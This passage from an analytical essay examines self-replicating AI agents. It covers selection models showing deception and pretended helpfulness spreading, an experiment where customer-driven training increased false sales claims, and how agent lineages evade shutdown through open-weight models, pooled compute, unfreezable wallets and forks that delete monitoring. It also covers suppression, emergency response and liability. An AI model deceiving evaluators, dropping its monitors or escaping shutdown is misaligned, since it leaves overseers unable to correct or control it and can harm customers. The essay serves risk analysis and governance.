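where y_n(t) is the amount now running program n, f_n is that program's fitness, and Q_mn is the share of its successors that it builds to design m. The sum covers all the programs that design m as a successor. If ten computers run a program with a fitness of 1.5, and it builds 80% of its successors to design A and 20% to design B, the next generation has 12 computers running A and three running B.

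The parent's fitness determines how much computing power is available to create its successors, A and B, regardless of their quality. Their own fitness matters only one generation later, when they need computing power to create successors of their own. A program can therefore be very fit and still ruin its lineage by designing poor successors.

Programs can also differ in how well they design, a possibility that Zhang and colleagues built into their hyperagents.

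### Which lineage takes over?

To compare lineages over the long run, Harris defines a lineage exponent. If one unit of program n has grown into a lineage of size Z_n(s) after s generations, the exponent is

g_n = lim Z_n(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

This is the geometric mean of the lineage's growth factor per generation. A lineage that has grown from 1 unit to 64 in six generations has averaged 2, because 2⁶ = 64. The exponent is the value this average converges to. The average may never converge, for instance if fitness alternates between 1 and 2 and stays at each value for longer each time, so Harris also defines an upper and a lower exponent.

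The takeover criterion divides the population into two groups. If the lower exponent of one group is greater than the upper exponent of the other, the first group's share approaches 100% because growth compounds. If the first group grows by a factor of at least b each generation and the second by at most a, with b greater than a, then after t generations the ratio of their sizes has grown by a factor of at least (b/a)^t, which increases without bound.

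The criterion does not depend on early results. In this example, lineage A has a fitness of 1.5 throughout. Lineage B has a fitness of 1.0 for five generations, perhaps because its agents spend their surplus on research, and 1.8 after that.

| Generation | Size of A | Size of B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 1 | 12% |
| 10 | 57.7 | 18.9 | 25% |
| 16 | 657 | 643 | 49% |
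| 17 | 985 | 1,157 | 54% |
| 30 | 192,000 | 2,409,000 | 93% |

B overtakes A in generation 17. An investor who compared their growth in generation 5 would have chosen A.

B might not last that long in a real market. Harris's model tracks averages, so a lineage with a fitness of 1.0 stays the same size, but a real agent has a whole number of successors, sometimes none. If B began as a single agent and each agent's number of successors followed a Poisson distribution with a mean of one, B would have a 73% chance of dying out by generation 5. Selection can favor patient lineages only if they have enough money or instances to survive the wait.

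Nobody can observe an exponent directly, because it depends on the whole future. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its descendants, uses a rough substitute. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) traces the name of its measure, clade-level metaproductivity, to the biologist Huxley's idea of a clade, an ancestor with all its descendants. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the system records how often each clade's members have succeeded, draws a random success rate from the range that fits this record, and expands the clade with the highest draw. A clade with few results has a wide range, so it can still be chosen. But a clade's past successes may predict its future poorly, as they would for lineage B.

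Harris also proved that a descendant's exponent can never be higher than its ancestor's, because whatever the descendant achieves also counts towards the ancestor's lineage. In one example, the first program has a fitness of 1, its two children have 1.5 and 0.5, and the steps up or down halve in each later generation. The better child's descendants can approach a fitness of 2, while the worse child's can never rise above 1. The tree does not allow copying between branches, but in a market with public code, the worse child's descendants could recover by copying a method from the other branch.

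### Why fitness can fall

In Harris's basic model, average fitness need not rise. A program with fitness 1.5 might design only successors with fitness 1.0, and those might design nothing better. Even if people kept giving the most computing power to the fittest program in each generation, the average would still fall from 1.5 to 1.0.

Harris considers two ways to limit the damage. The weaker one requires at least a fraction η of each program's successors to have designs no worse than its own. The population's long-run growth factor is then at least η × f*, where f* is the highest fitness that any program in the tree can reach or approach. This bound can be low. If η is 10% and f* is 2, it is 0.2, so the population could still shrink by four-fifths in each generation.

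The stronger condition requires every program to build at least a fraction η of its successors as locked copies, which are exact copies of itself that keep the same fitness and produce only exact copies. A locked copy is like one of Maxwell's clone children, except that all its descendants are clones too. The table shows what happens in the example if 10% of the first program's successors are locked copies.

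| Generation | Average fitness without locking | Average fitness with locking | Share of locked copies of the first program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | none yet |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 10% |
| 7 | 1.00 | 1.28 | 56% |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 99.6% |

Harris proved that with locking and a finite f*, average fitness approaches f* and almost the whole population ends up close to it. The proof uses the takeover criterion. For example, if f* is 2 and η is 10%, the population can be divided into locked copies with a fitness above 1.9 and everything else. The locked group keeps all its descendants, and some of its members multiply by more than 1.9 each generation. The other group cannot grow that fast, because its members either have a fitness of 1.9 or less or put at least a tenth of their successors into the locked group, which leaves at most 90% of 2, or 1.8, in their own group. The locked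 group therefore takes over, and the same argument works for any threshold between 1.8 and 2.

As a result, almost every program ends up as a locked copy, which no longer designs anything new. The argument also depends on fitness having an upper limit. Without one, each generation's best program could be so successful that it outweighed everything before it, even if nearly 90% of its successors were useless. Average fitness could then grow without limit while most running programs were failures.

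The archive in *Darwin Gödel Machine* had a similar effect to locking because it kept old agents available as parents. However, storing an old agent costs almost nothing, whereas a locked copy of a self-maintaining agent has to keep paying its bills. The locked copy's fitness may also fall even though its code does not change, for example if better forks take its customers.

High fitness is good for people only if it goes with usefulness. Harris showed that if average usefulness depends smoothly on fitness, it settles at the value corresponding to f*. But this assumes that no single program can do unlimited harm. If one faulty program could cause a catastrophe, having nearly all the others converge on the best design would not help much.

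### Selection for deception

Harris then divides fitness into two parts:

f = f_C + f_D

One part of a program's fitness comes from genuine capability and the other from deceiving the people who evaluate it. Harris assumes that a program can have any combination of the two, and that deceptiveness doesn't affect how well a program designs capable successors. Under locking and bounded fitness, the population then approaches the maximum of both capability and deception.

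Suppose capability can add up to 1.2 to an agent's fitness and deception up to 0.4. A fully capable, honest agent has a fitness of 1.2, and an equally capable agent that also deceives has 1.6. If the deceptive agents start as 1% of the population, they are the majority after 16 generations. Purely deceptive agents die out because a fitness of 0.4 is too low to compete.

The result depends on adding the two parts together, but in practice, deception can reduce the rewards of being useful, because customers leave when they discover it. If the invoice agent lost eight of its 60 daily invoices because of its fraud, its surplus would fall from $9.40 to $7.80 a day, less than the honest version's $8.00. Harris's result is therefore most worrying where people rarely discover deception.

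Harris's remedy is to base reproduction on objective criteria, such as automated tests, instead of human judgment. A program gains nothing by deceiving people if their opinions don't affect how much computing power it gets. The convergence theorem also supports putting an upper limit on fitness and keeping locked copies to preserve what earlier programs achieved.

Harris acknowledges that programs could still score well on a test without doing the job. In Zhang and colleagues' tool-use experiment, an agent cheated and fooled an automatic detector. Its score would also have misled anyone who trusted it, so removing people from the evaluation does not always protect them from deception.

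Capping fitness would not by itself remove the reward for deception either. If people capped it at 1.2 in the example, a fully capable agent would gain nothing by deceiving them. But an agent that got only 0.8 from capability could reach the cap by adding 0.4 from deception, and selection would no longer favour the fully capable one.

### Is profit an objective criterion?

An agent's profit depends on what customers believe about its work, and those beliefs may be wrong even if every payment is recorded exactly. Profit looks like an objective criterion because a program can read it from a ledger without an evaluator's opinion.

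El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when language models learn from customers' choices. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote competing sales pitches for 1,024 electronics products from Amazon. Another model played 20 customers with different personalities, who explained their reactions and chose between the pitches. El and Zou trained each model on its winning pitches. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the customers' reactions. They tested the models on another 1,024 products.

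| Model and training | Gain in win rate over the untrained model | Pitches with false claims, before | Pitches with false claims, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, winning pitches | 6.3 points | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and reactions | 5.9 points | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, winning pitches | 0.1 points | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and reactions | 0.5 points | 0.91% | 1.27% |

False claims increased in all four cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The absolute increases were small, at most about five extra misleading pitches per thousand. Real people also preferred the pitches of the Llama model trained on reactions, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. Qwen's false claims rose the most even though its sales barely rose, so higher sales cannot explain the whole increase. In a similar test with social media posts, false information rose sharply for Qwen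 and fell for Llama.

The experiment therefore modestly supports the view that selecting for profit can reward deception. It involved training rather than agents that reproduce, but copying the most successful sales pitches from one generation of agents to the next would apply the same standard.

Profit can be more or less objective, depending on what triggers the payment. If a customer's own software runs tests and pays for every repair that passes, the agent's income doesn't depend on anyone's impression of it, though the agent can still exploit gaps in the tests. If a customer pays after glancing at a spreadsheet, human judgment determines the agent's fitness, as in Harris's deception model. A token's price is even less objective, because it depends on what buyers expect other buyers to believe.

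### Who sets the fitness function?

Harris's model works well for a laboratory, where researchers choose the tests and own the computers. In a market of forks, people influence the fitness function through thousands of separate payments, so nobody can replace it with a better one.

The model also leaves out most interactions between rivals. A program's fitness cannot depend on how many competitors it has, whereas the invoice agent loses money if too many copies share its customers. Programs cannot communicate, form coalitions, merge code from two lineages, or change how they design successors in response to the rest of the population. Harris lists these omissions and calls the conclusions provisional.

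The convergence theorem is therefore a poor forecast for a market of forks, where the fittest design may change whenever a competitor arrives. The deception result is more robust because it holds as long as deceptive agents have a lasting advantage, even if the population never converges.

People might also intervene at a step that Harris's model does not treat separately. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes between generating a possible change, selecting it and committing to it. In Harris's model, the people who allocate computing power have no say over a design until it is running. The same is true of Conway's automaton. Requiring somebody else to approve each new version would give people some control over the design step, although an agent with no operator might have nobody to ask.

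### When people respond

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Harris, but a model from November 2026 adds people who react to what AI systems do, one of the elements that had been missing. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes lineages that use their revenue to finance new instances. An instance can spend all its resources on reproduction or give up a fraction of them to help people. Lo and Zhao call the second option alignment.

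In one version, people penalise instances they judge to be selfish by allowing them fewer successors. These judgements are wrong in 10% of cases. An instance loses 10% of its successors by helping people, 15% by pretending to help, and 20% by reproducing outside the channels that people control. The table shows each type's number of successors relative to an unpenalised selfish instance.

| Penalty | Selfish | Genuinely helpful | Pretends to help | Escapes control |
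|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Selfishness remains profitable if the penalty is weak, but a severe penalty favours pretence, because honest instances are penalised whenever people misjudge them, while pretenders have spent resources to be safe from penalties. Genuine help is favoured only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. More accurate judging makes this range much wider. If people made mistakes in 5% of cases, any penalty above 11% would favour genuine help.

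Deception always spreads in Harris's additive model, but not always in this one, because here it uses resources and honest behaviour can use fewer. The numbers are invented, however. If pretending to help used fewer resources than helping, no penalty would make genuine help the winning strategy.

Helpful behaviour can also spread without penalties. Instances of a lineage often share code and suppliers, so one failure can stop them all, and people may choose to restart those that have been helpful. Alignment then works like insurance. If people offer no other reward, the share of helpful behaviour that makes a lineage grow fastest is

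p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r, where r = 2s − 1

or zero if this is negative, and 100% if it is more than that. Here p is the chance of a shared failure in each generation, c is the cost of helping, and s is how accurately people direct their support to helpful instances. The ratio h_A/h_H compares the lineage's ability to restore itself with people's ability to restore it.

If failures happen in 2% of generations and helping causes a 10% loss, the best share is 20% when people judge perfectly and the lineage cannot restore itself. The best share drops to 8% when people judge correctly 90% of the time, and to zero when their accuracy falls below about 86%. People may also stop checking, because the burden falls on those who check while everyone shares the benefit.

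Self-repair also weakens the incentive to help. With these numbers, even if people judge perfectly, selection stops favouring any help once a lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can. StorJ's design already included some self-repair, since an instance in trouble could move to other hosts.

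## What would make a population of such agents hard to stop?

A StorJ instance that could move to another host would have survived the closure of any one account. A population is harder to stop than a single instance because its members can replace each other. Whether it lasts depends on how fast new instances start, how fast old ones disappear, and whether the people who could cut off its supplies have any reason to.

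### Births and removals

Qu and colleagues write the condition for a lineage to persist as

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

where λ_spawn is the rate at which new working instances appear and λ_takedown is the rate at which other people shut instances down. Bankruptcies belong on the right-hand side too, since they end an instance just as surely. For now, a lack of customers probably ends more agents than any authority does.

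Suppose a lineage has 1,000 instances, and every 100 of them launch 20 new ones a month.

| Removals a month per 100 instances | Monthly change | Instances after one year | Instances after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | +5% | 1,796 | 18,679 |
| 19 | +1% | 1,127 | 1,817 |
| 21 | −1% | 886 | 547 |
| 25 | −5% | 540 | 46 |

Raising removals from 19 to 21 a month per 100 instances turns growth into decline, but the decline can be slow. Even at 25 removals, the lineage takes more than 11 years to shrink from 1,000 instances to one.

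The table keeps the spawn rate fixed, but in a real market removals could raise it, because customers who lose their supplier look for another. Suppose a population of invoice agents shares 60,000 invoices a day and launches one child for every $240 of surplus, the amount an agent must save to launch its first child. If 20% of the agents are removed each month, the population settles at about 2,500. If removals double to 40%, it settles at about 1,800, only 28% lower, because the survivors have more customers and can afford children sooner. Culling animals runs into the same problem when the survivors have more to eat.

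A shared supplier makes a lineage easier to stop. If a lineage growing at 5% a month has a third of its instances on one host and that host expels them, it needs between eight and nine months to recover. If every instance uses the same language model and the supplier blocks them all, the lineage stops that day, however fast it was growing.

### Models and servers

The company that runs an agent's language model can therefore be the most powerful party. It loses that power if the agent can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, it may be effectively impossible to stop people from running a released model that fits on an unmonitored group of computers. Even if the authorities found one copy, they would struggle to verify that nobody had made others.

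Running its own model makes an agent more independent but also raises its costs. The fork in the earlier example that does this pays $10 a day for a larger server, so it needs 32 invoices a day to break even, compared with 15 for the original. An agent can avoid most of that cost by buying from a service that runs open-weight models for many customers. Some of these services already accept cryptocurrency and don't require an account, according to *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a work of speculative design about agents that outlive their owners. A service can still refuse to supply an agent, but other services can sell the same model.

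Hosting companies can delete an agent or turn off the machine it runs on, and a government can order the hosts in its own country to do so. A TEE protects an agent's key and code from the host, but the host can still switch the machine off. Hu and Rong found that Spore.fun's developers had a kill switch, so *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* is wrong to describe Spore.fun's agents as running with no human able to stop them.

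Networks that pool computers from many owners are a bigger obstacle. They sell computing time to anyone, including a program, without checking who is buying. Each owner can block an agent only from their own computers. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the main difficulty with agents that copy themselves in open environments is that no party has the authority to enforce a shutdown everywhere. An organisation may believe it has retired its agents while copies keep running as a "shadow population". Allen and colleagues list how to detect and shut down such agents as an open research question.

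### Money, audiences and investors

Banks can freeze accounts and halt payments, but Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, point out that nobody can freeze a wallet or reverse a transfer on a blockchain. A blockchain's users can in principle agree to change the ledger itself, but they would not do that to stop an invoice agent. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, recall that halting one faulty contract, The DAO, in 2016 required a disputed change to the whole Ethereum network.

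Marino and Juels's point holds for a network's own currency, but not for the main dollar-pegged tokens, which their issuers can freeze. An agent that holds bitcoin instead avoids that risk, but may be unable to pay its rent if bitcoin's price falls.

Marino and Juels also see some control at the exchanges where people turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money, and at companies that hold customers' keys. An agent that pays its host directly in cryptocurrency doesn't need an exchange. But the host probably needs ordinary money to pay for electricity, so regulators could put pressure on the host instead. Lax exchanges and exchanges in countries that don't regulate them weaken this control.

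An agent also needs to reach people. Social networks and marketplaces can suspend its accounts, as X could have done to Spore.fun's agents, and search engines can leave it out of their results. An agent can set up its own website without a platform's permission, but the customers are still on the platform. Hu and Fangting expect this kind of control to matter most where nobody can switch an agent off. In what they describe as "quarantine rather than culling", websites would delist the agent, token issuers would freeze its funds, and data suppliers would refuse to serve it.

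Investors have the least control over such an agent. They can refuse to put in more money, but an agent that covers its costs from its earnings doesn't need it, and people who bought its token usually cannot demand a refund. Bankruptcy is not always final either. Hu and Fangting note that an agent whose code and wallet are on a blockchain merely freezes when its money runs out, and anyone can revive it years later by sending more. If an agent on a rented server runs out of money, the host deletes it, and it is lost for good unless someone has kept its files and key.

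An agent needs a model, a server, a way to pay and a way to find customers all at the same time, so cutting off any one of them can stop it. But it needs only one willing supplier of each, which makes it harder to stop.

### Who would want to stop them?

Many of the people with the power to cut off an agent make money from it. A thousand invoice agents that each pay $2 a day for servers and storage spend $730,000 a year. A host that expels them loses that income to a less scrupulous host. Conway Research sells computing to the automatons that run its code. Customers also benefit, because agents with no owner to pay charge lower prices.

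Developers have a financial reason to make agents hard to stop. In response to the objection that no developer would want an agent that nobody controls, Qu and colleagues argue that most threats to a working agent come from platforms, which suspend its accounts, limit its access or change their policies. An agent that depends on no single platform earns more reliably, so a developer could make an agent very hard to shut down just by protecting its income.

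Safeguards, by contrast, can slow an agent's reproduction. Suppose the invoice agent's code sends a record of every action to an outside monitor, which can shut the agent down, and this costs $2 a day. The agent then needs 40 days to afford its first child, while a fork that deletes the feature needs 30. The unmonitored version can spread even if nobody wants a dangerous agent, and if the code is public, the original developer cannot prevent the deletion. The safeguard survives only if it brings in at least as much money as it costs, for example because customers or hosts insist on it.

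### Does suppression breed resistance?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that trying to suppress evolving AI can make it harder to suppress. In a passage that Boudry quotes from *Evolvable AI*, they write that imperfect containment of an evolving organism is "bound to undermine its own efficiency". Antibiotics kill vulnerable bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. Similarly, removing the agents that are easy to remove leaves more customers and computers for the rest.

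An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Of 1,000 agents, 990 use ordinary hosts, and ten use expensive hosts that ignore most removal requests. Each month, the ordinary agents launch 20 children per 100 instances, while the resistant ones can afford only 15. Without suppression, both types lose five per 100 to bankruptcy, so the ordinary type grows faster and resistance stays rare. The authorities then begin a campaign that raises losses among ordinary agents to 30 per 100 but doesn't affect the resistant ones.

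| Months since the campaign began | Ordinary | Resistant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 12 | 280 | 31 | 311 |
| 24 | 79 | 98 | 177 |
| 36 | 22 | 309 | 331 |
| 48 | 6 | 970 | 976 |

For two years the campaign looks like a success. After four years the population is almost back to its original size, and the original method fails against nearly all of it.

Müller and colleagues say that this will happen unless control is 100% efficient, which is stricter than the arithmetic requires. Suppression works if it removes agents of every type faster than they can reproduce. In the example, losses of 16 per 100 would make the resistant agents decline too. A campaign can therefore miss many ordinary agents and still succeed, as long as it doesn't let a rare type keep growing.

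Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once because a bacterium that resists one will probably die from another. Cutting off several resources at once could work against agents for the same reason. If one agent in 100 can do without ordinary hosts, one in 100 without ordinary payment and one in 100 without a commercial model, and these abilities are independent, only one in a million can do without all three. The abilities may not be independent, though, because a developer who worries about losing one resource will probably prepare for losing the others.

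Agents can also acquire resistance faster than bacteria, which depend on chance mutations or genes picked up from neighbouring bacteria. An agent that can rewrite its code could read about a new restriction and design a response. If the response is public, unrelated lineages could copy it within days.

### Forty years of malware

Boudry agrees that if AI systems did reproduce in the wild, stamping them out completely would probably be very hard, and that such a release seems likely to happen eventually, by accident or through malice. But Boudry disagrees about how bad the result would be. The closest precedent is malware, which has spread between computers since the 1980s. Some viruses alter their own code to avoid detection, yet antivirus companies have kept adapting. In a discussion below the essay, Boudry calls the outcome "a permanent arms race, never a decisive victory for either side".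 Parasites, similarly, seldom wipe out their hosts.

This is good evidence that self-copying software need not be a catastrophe, contrary to the fears of Müller and colleagues. It is also evidence that people cannot get rid of such software, which supports their view that it resists removal.

Self-maintaining agents are harder to stop than malware in one way and easier in another. An agent that pays its rent is a customer, so the owner of the machine has no reason to look for it. A reader of the essay observed that feral software would constantly have to fight for computing power, because every processor has an owner who wants it for something else, but this is true of a virus, which steals what it uses. An invoice agent can't hide as a virus can, because it has to advertise. Anyone who can hire it can find it, and its payments may be visible on a public ledger.

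A more serious difference from malware is that these agents could redesign themselves. A virus that alters its own code usually changes its appearance but not its method of attack, and a person has to write the next method. An agent built on a language model could write that method itself, so comparing it with malware understates how quickly it could respond to a defence. It might also turn to theft if its suppliers cut it off. Müller and colleagues cite 2026 research in which language models broke into computers and copied themselves onto them.

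Defenders have language models too, and the reassurance depends on Boudry's expectation that obedient AI systems will hunt down the feral ones. Boudry's own exception to the rule about predators is that early humans exterminated several large species because they were so much cleverer than their prey. Boudry thinks feral AI would not have that advantage, since it would face domesticated AI of similar ability. This seems reasonable while the most capable models belong to companies that can restrict them, and while those companies and the authorities spend money on the hunt. It becomes less reasonable if a leading model's weights become public.

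In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry also makes a biological comparison with viruses, arguing that they often become milder over time because a dead host doesn't spread them. Boudry offers this as a reason to expect less harm from feral AI.

Something similar could happen to agents that need customers, since people quickly drop a supplier that harms them. But this pressure does not protect anyone else. The fork that sells supplier lists, for example, can treat its customers well in every way they notice.

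### Controlling reproduction

Müller and colleagues want people to keep complete, central control over how AI reproduces. That is most feasible for the largest models, because few companies can train them. It is much harder for agents that consist of a few text files, which anyone can copy.

Rana and Singh turn the idea into specific rules for developers of high-impact agents. No agent may acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. Every variant must carry a signature that its issuer can revoke. Developers must keep records of each lineage's prompts, memories and tools, and test before release whether the agent still accepts shutdown in unfamiliar conditions.

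No developer could build a self-maintaining agent while following the first of these rules, so a developer who wanted one would ignore the rules. The rules would therefore have to apply to hosts too. If hosts ran only agents with valid signatures, a fork that deleted a safeguard would lose its server, so keeping the safeguard would be worth the $2 a day it costs.

Someone would have to check the code before signing it. Allen and colleagues describe a way to do this without publishing the code. A language model inside a TEE inspects the agent and issues a verdict tied to the code's hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the code does. An altered fork would therefore need a new audit. It is still unknown how well such audits detect deliberately hidden faults.

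Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents but warns that precaution has downsides too, citing the deaths from air pollution that followed opposition to nuclear power. A ban on self-maintaining agents would sacrifice few benefits at present, because so few of them have paying customers, but it would sacrifice more if they became useful.

### Watching purchases and adding costs

Qu and colleagues prefer measures that act on an agent's surroundings, such as monitoring purchases of computing for patterns that suggest an automated buyer. Monitoring could reveal a lineage that opens hundreds of accounts in a week, but an invoice agent that spends $2 a day looks much like any other small customer. Suppose a host has a million customers, 1,000 of which are agents, and its monitoring catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 agents and 9,990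 other customers, so only about one in 12 flagged accounts would belong to an agent.

The host would then need a second check, such as asking for proof that a person is in charge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models still could not reliably pass identity checks. These checks may not stop agents for long, because models are improving and, as Qu and colleagues point out, agents can already hire people through websites.

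They also propose making fully automated participation more expensive, which lowers the spawn rate instead of raising the takedown rate. If hosts required a $120 deposit for every new automated account, the invoice agent would need 45 days instead of 30 to afford its first child.

A flat charge can favour dishonest agents. A fee of $8 a day would leave the honest invoice agent with no surplus, while the fork that sells customers' data would still make $3 a day and could keep reproducing. A deposit that an agent loses for misconduct avoids this problem, but only if somebody detects the misconduct. Ordinary businesses that automate their purchases would also have to pay such charges, and agents would have a reason to move to hosts that don't impose them.

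Allen and colleagues suggest limits within the payment system, such as spending caps and "circuit breakers" that suspend an agent when its spending suddenly changes. A cap could slow reproduction, since every child has to be paid for. But it has to be enforced by something the agent cannot avoid, such as a token's issuer, because a fork can easily delete a limit from its own code.

### Emergency shutdowns

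In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) considers what to do if prevention fails. The plan targets "survival dependencies" such as data centres, networks and electricity. Responses range from isolating one system, through shutting down regions of the cloud, to cutting off power over wide areas. Gruetzemacher reserves wide-area power cuts for threats to humanity as a whole, because they would interrupt medical care, food and water for possibly billions of people.

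One of the plan's scenarios is a swarm of simple agents that copy themselves across cloud servers and home devices and together are difficult to eradicate. Shutting down a network stops such a swarm only while the network is off. Gruetzemacher warns that the problem returns if people restore service before eliminating the agents. An agent whose distinctive files take up 50 kilobytes could stay on almost any device until service returns.

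Vermeer, a researcher at the think tank RAND, examined two more drastic proposals, shutting down the global internet and destroying electronics with electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions. Neither could be justified against agents that do routine work such as processing invoices, so a population that does only moderate harm might be safe from the measures most likely to end it.

Vermeer also considered filling computers with harmless programs that compete with a rogue AI for resources, but was not sure they would win. A gentler version may be more promising against self-maintaining agents. A well-behaved agent that offers the same service at a lower price takes away the income the others need, and no authority has to find them first.

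### Fewer agents, or none?

Qu and colleagues conclude that centralised control "affects prevalence, not existence". An agent can spread across providers and countries, and some developers will ignore the law out of curiosity, ideology or malice. The researchers add that such agents can matter even if they are rare, since early malware was rare too.

They are right that control cannot rule out every future launch. While the code is public and one supplier of each necessity is willing, anyone can start again. But a particular lineage can certainly come to an end, even if it meets their condition. If births and removals happen independently and at constant rates, a lineage of n instances eventually dies out with probability

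(λ_takedown / λ_spawn)^n, when λ_spawn is the larger

If there are 20 births and 19 removals a month per 100 agents, a lineage that starts with one agent has a 95% chance of dying out. The chance is 60% for a lineage that starts with ten agents and 0.6% for one that starts with 100. Removing a few dozen agents early could therefore end a lineage that would later survive the loss of thousands.

The number of agents also affects how they evolve. A small population produces fewer variants, so it is less likely to include one that resists removal, and it has less money to spend on improving its code. Keeping the agents rare would slow the evolution that makes them harder to remove, even if it didn't eliminate them.

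## Who answers for an agent that nobody runs?

Switching off an agent does not repay the people it has harmed. Suppose a developer publishes the invoice agent's code and launches one copy. That copy launches a child, and the child launches a grandchild with changes written by an anonymous outsider, as a StorJ instance might have done. People who bought the grandchild's token funded its launch. The altered code enters an invoice for $2,000 as $20,000, and the customer pays it. The supplier goes bankrupt before returning the extra $18,000, and the grandchild's wallet holds only $300.

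### The developer and the author of the fork

Courts do not treat software as a legal actor, so they look for a person or company that developed, deployed or operated it. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 Florida case in which a federal judge refused to dismiss a product liability lawsuit against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide. The judge did not decide whether the developers were liable. The invoice agent's developer is in a better position than they were because two generations separate that developer from the faulty code.

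Bayern suggests in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that a designer could still be negligent for setting an unreasonably dangerous system in motion. The developer's own code read invoices correctly, so the customer would do better to challenge the decision to let agents accept code from strangers. Maxwell's safeguards mainly protect the parent's money, so a developer who copied them could not easily claim to have protected customers. The customer's case would be weaker if the developer had only published the code and the outsider had launched the fork.

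The outsider made the mistake and is the obvious person to sue, but the customer has to identify them first. A blockchain shows addresses instead of names. Marino and Juels explain that a person's name may be revealed when they exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, though people can avoid this by using "mixers", which hide where money came from. Under Maxwell's contract the outsider gets a repayment with interest, so the customer would at least have a payment to trace.

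The EU's AI Act does not fill this gap. Its duties fall mainly on providers, who develop an AI system, or have one developed, and supply it under their own name, and on deployers, who use one in their work. Both are people or organisations, but another agent launched the grandchild. Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. This rule would apply to the outsider if reading invoices counted as high-risk, but it probably does not. Regulators enforce the Act with fines and orders, so the customer would need some other law to recover the $18,000.

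### Token holders and hosts

Token holders could owe more than they realise. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that makes decisions on a blockchain, usually through votes by token holders. According to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, a federal court in Southern California found that a DAO could be a general partnership, in which each partner may have to pay all of the business's debts. Somebody who had bought $50 of the grandchild's token could then owe the customer $18,000.

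That 2023 ruling, in a lawsuit against the bZx DAO, came at an early stage, when a judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true. In a similar case against the Lido DAO in 2024, a judge in Northern California let claims proceed against three investment firms that had allegedly taken part in running the DAO. The judge dismissed a fourth firm because the complaint contained too little detail about its role.

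Under American law, people are partners if they carry on a business together as co-owners. Spore.fun's token holders could vote on how the agents developed, so those who voted would look more like partners than those who only hoped to resell their tokens. The grandchild's token holders would have a good defence if their tokens carried no votes and no share of the profits.

The host is easy to find and can probably pay, but it may have done nothing wrong. Bayern argues that people who keep a physically dangerous system running could be liable to its victims. An invoice agent is not physically dangerous, and its host may not even know what the program does. The customer would have a better argument if the host had ignored earlier complaints.

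Making hosts liable for every loss would probably end this kind of hosting. At $2 a day, a host would need almost 25 years of rent from one agent to cover an $18,000 judgment. Hosts would refuse such agents or demand proof of insurance.

### A company with no members

A defendant normally has to be a person or an organisation, which usually rules out the simpler option of suing the agent itself. In 2011, Maxwell suggested that a StorJ instance could get around this by ordering the paperwork through a website to form a corporation that would own its assets. It would then create a subsidiary for each child. The child's users would later own the subsidiary, but its charter would give them little power over it.

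Bayern, a law professor, went further and asked whether a company needs any owners. The argument concerns the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are called members:

1. An LLC can own property, sign contracts, open a bank account and hire a lawyer, much as a person can.
2. Under a model statute that several US states had adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 days in a row without members. The law therefore already accepts that an LLC can have no members for a while, for example between a parent's death and the children's decision to join.
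3. The statute lists the rules that an LLC's founders cannot change, and the 90-day rule is not on the list.
4. A founder could therefore cancel the 90-day rule, put software in charge and leave.
5. One willing state is enough, because other states generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs.

The software would own nothing in its own name. The LLC would own everything, but no person would control the LLC.

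Bayern acknowledges that leaving the 90-day rule off the list may have been an oversight, which a legislature could easily correct. The scheme also protects its founder less than it seems to, because an LLC shields members from the company's debts but not from liability for their own negligence. The customer could still sue a founder who had been careless.

A person would probably have to set up the company, contrary to what Maxwell imagined. Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told a state commission that an AI probably could not start an LLC there because the process includes various "human touches", Government Technology reported. Running an existing company may be easier. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) cites a 2023 essay in *Science*, which Nay co-wrote, that found no clear bar to this in several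 states.

Some states have tried to settle the matter by denying AI legal personhood. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts twelve states with bills that deny AI personhood or declare that AI is not conscious. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee had passed theirs. Utah's law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, according to AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024). Such a law may not stop Bayern's scheme, because the legal person is the LLC and not the software that runs it.

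These laws would not help the customer either, since the grandchild has no legal personhood to lose. A Kentucky proposal deals more directly with responsibility, because it would also prevent people from using AI as a shield from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

### Making the wallet pay

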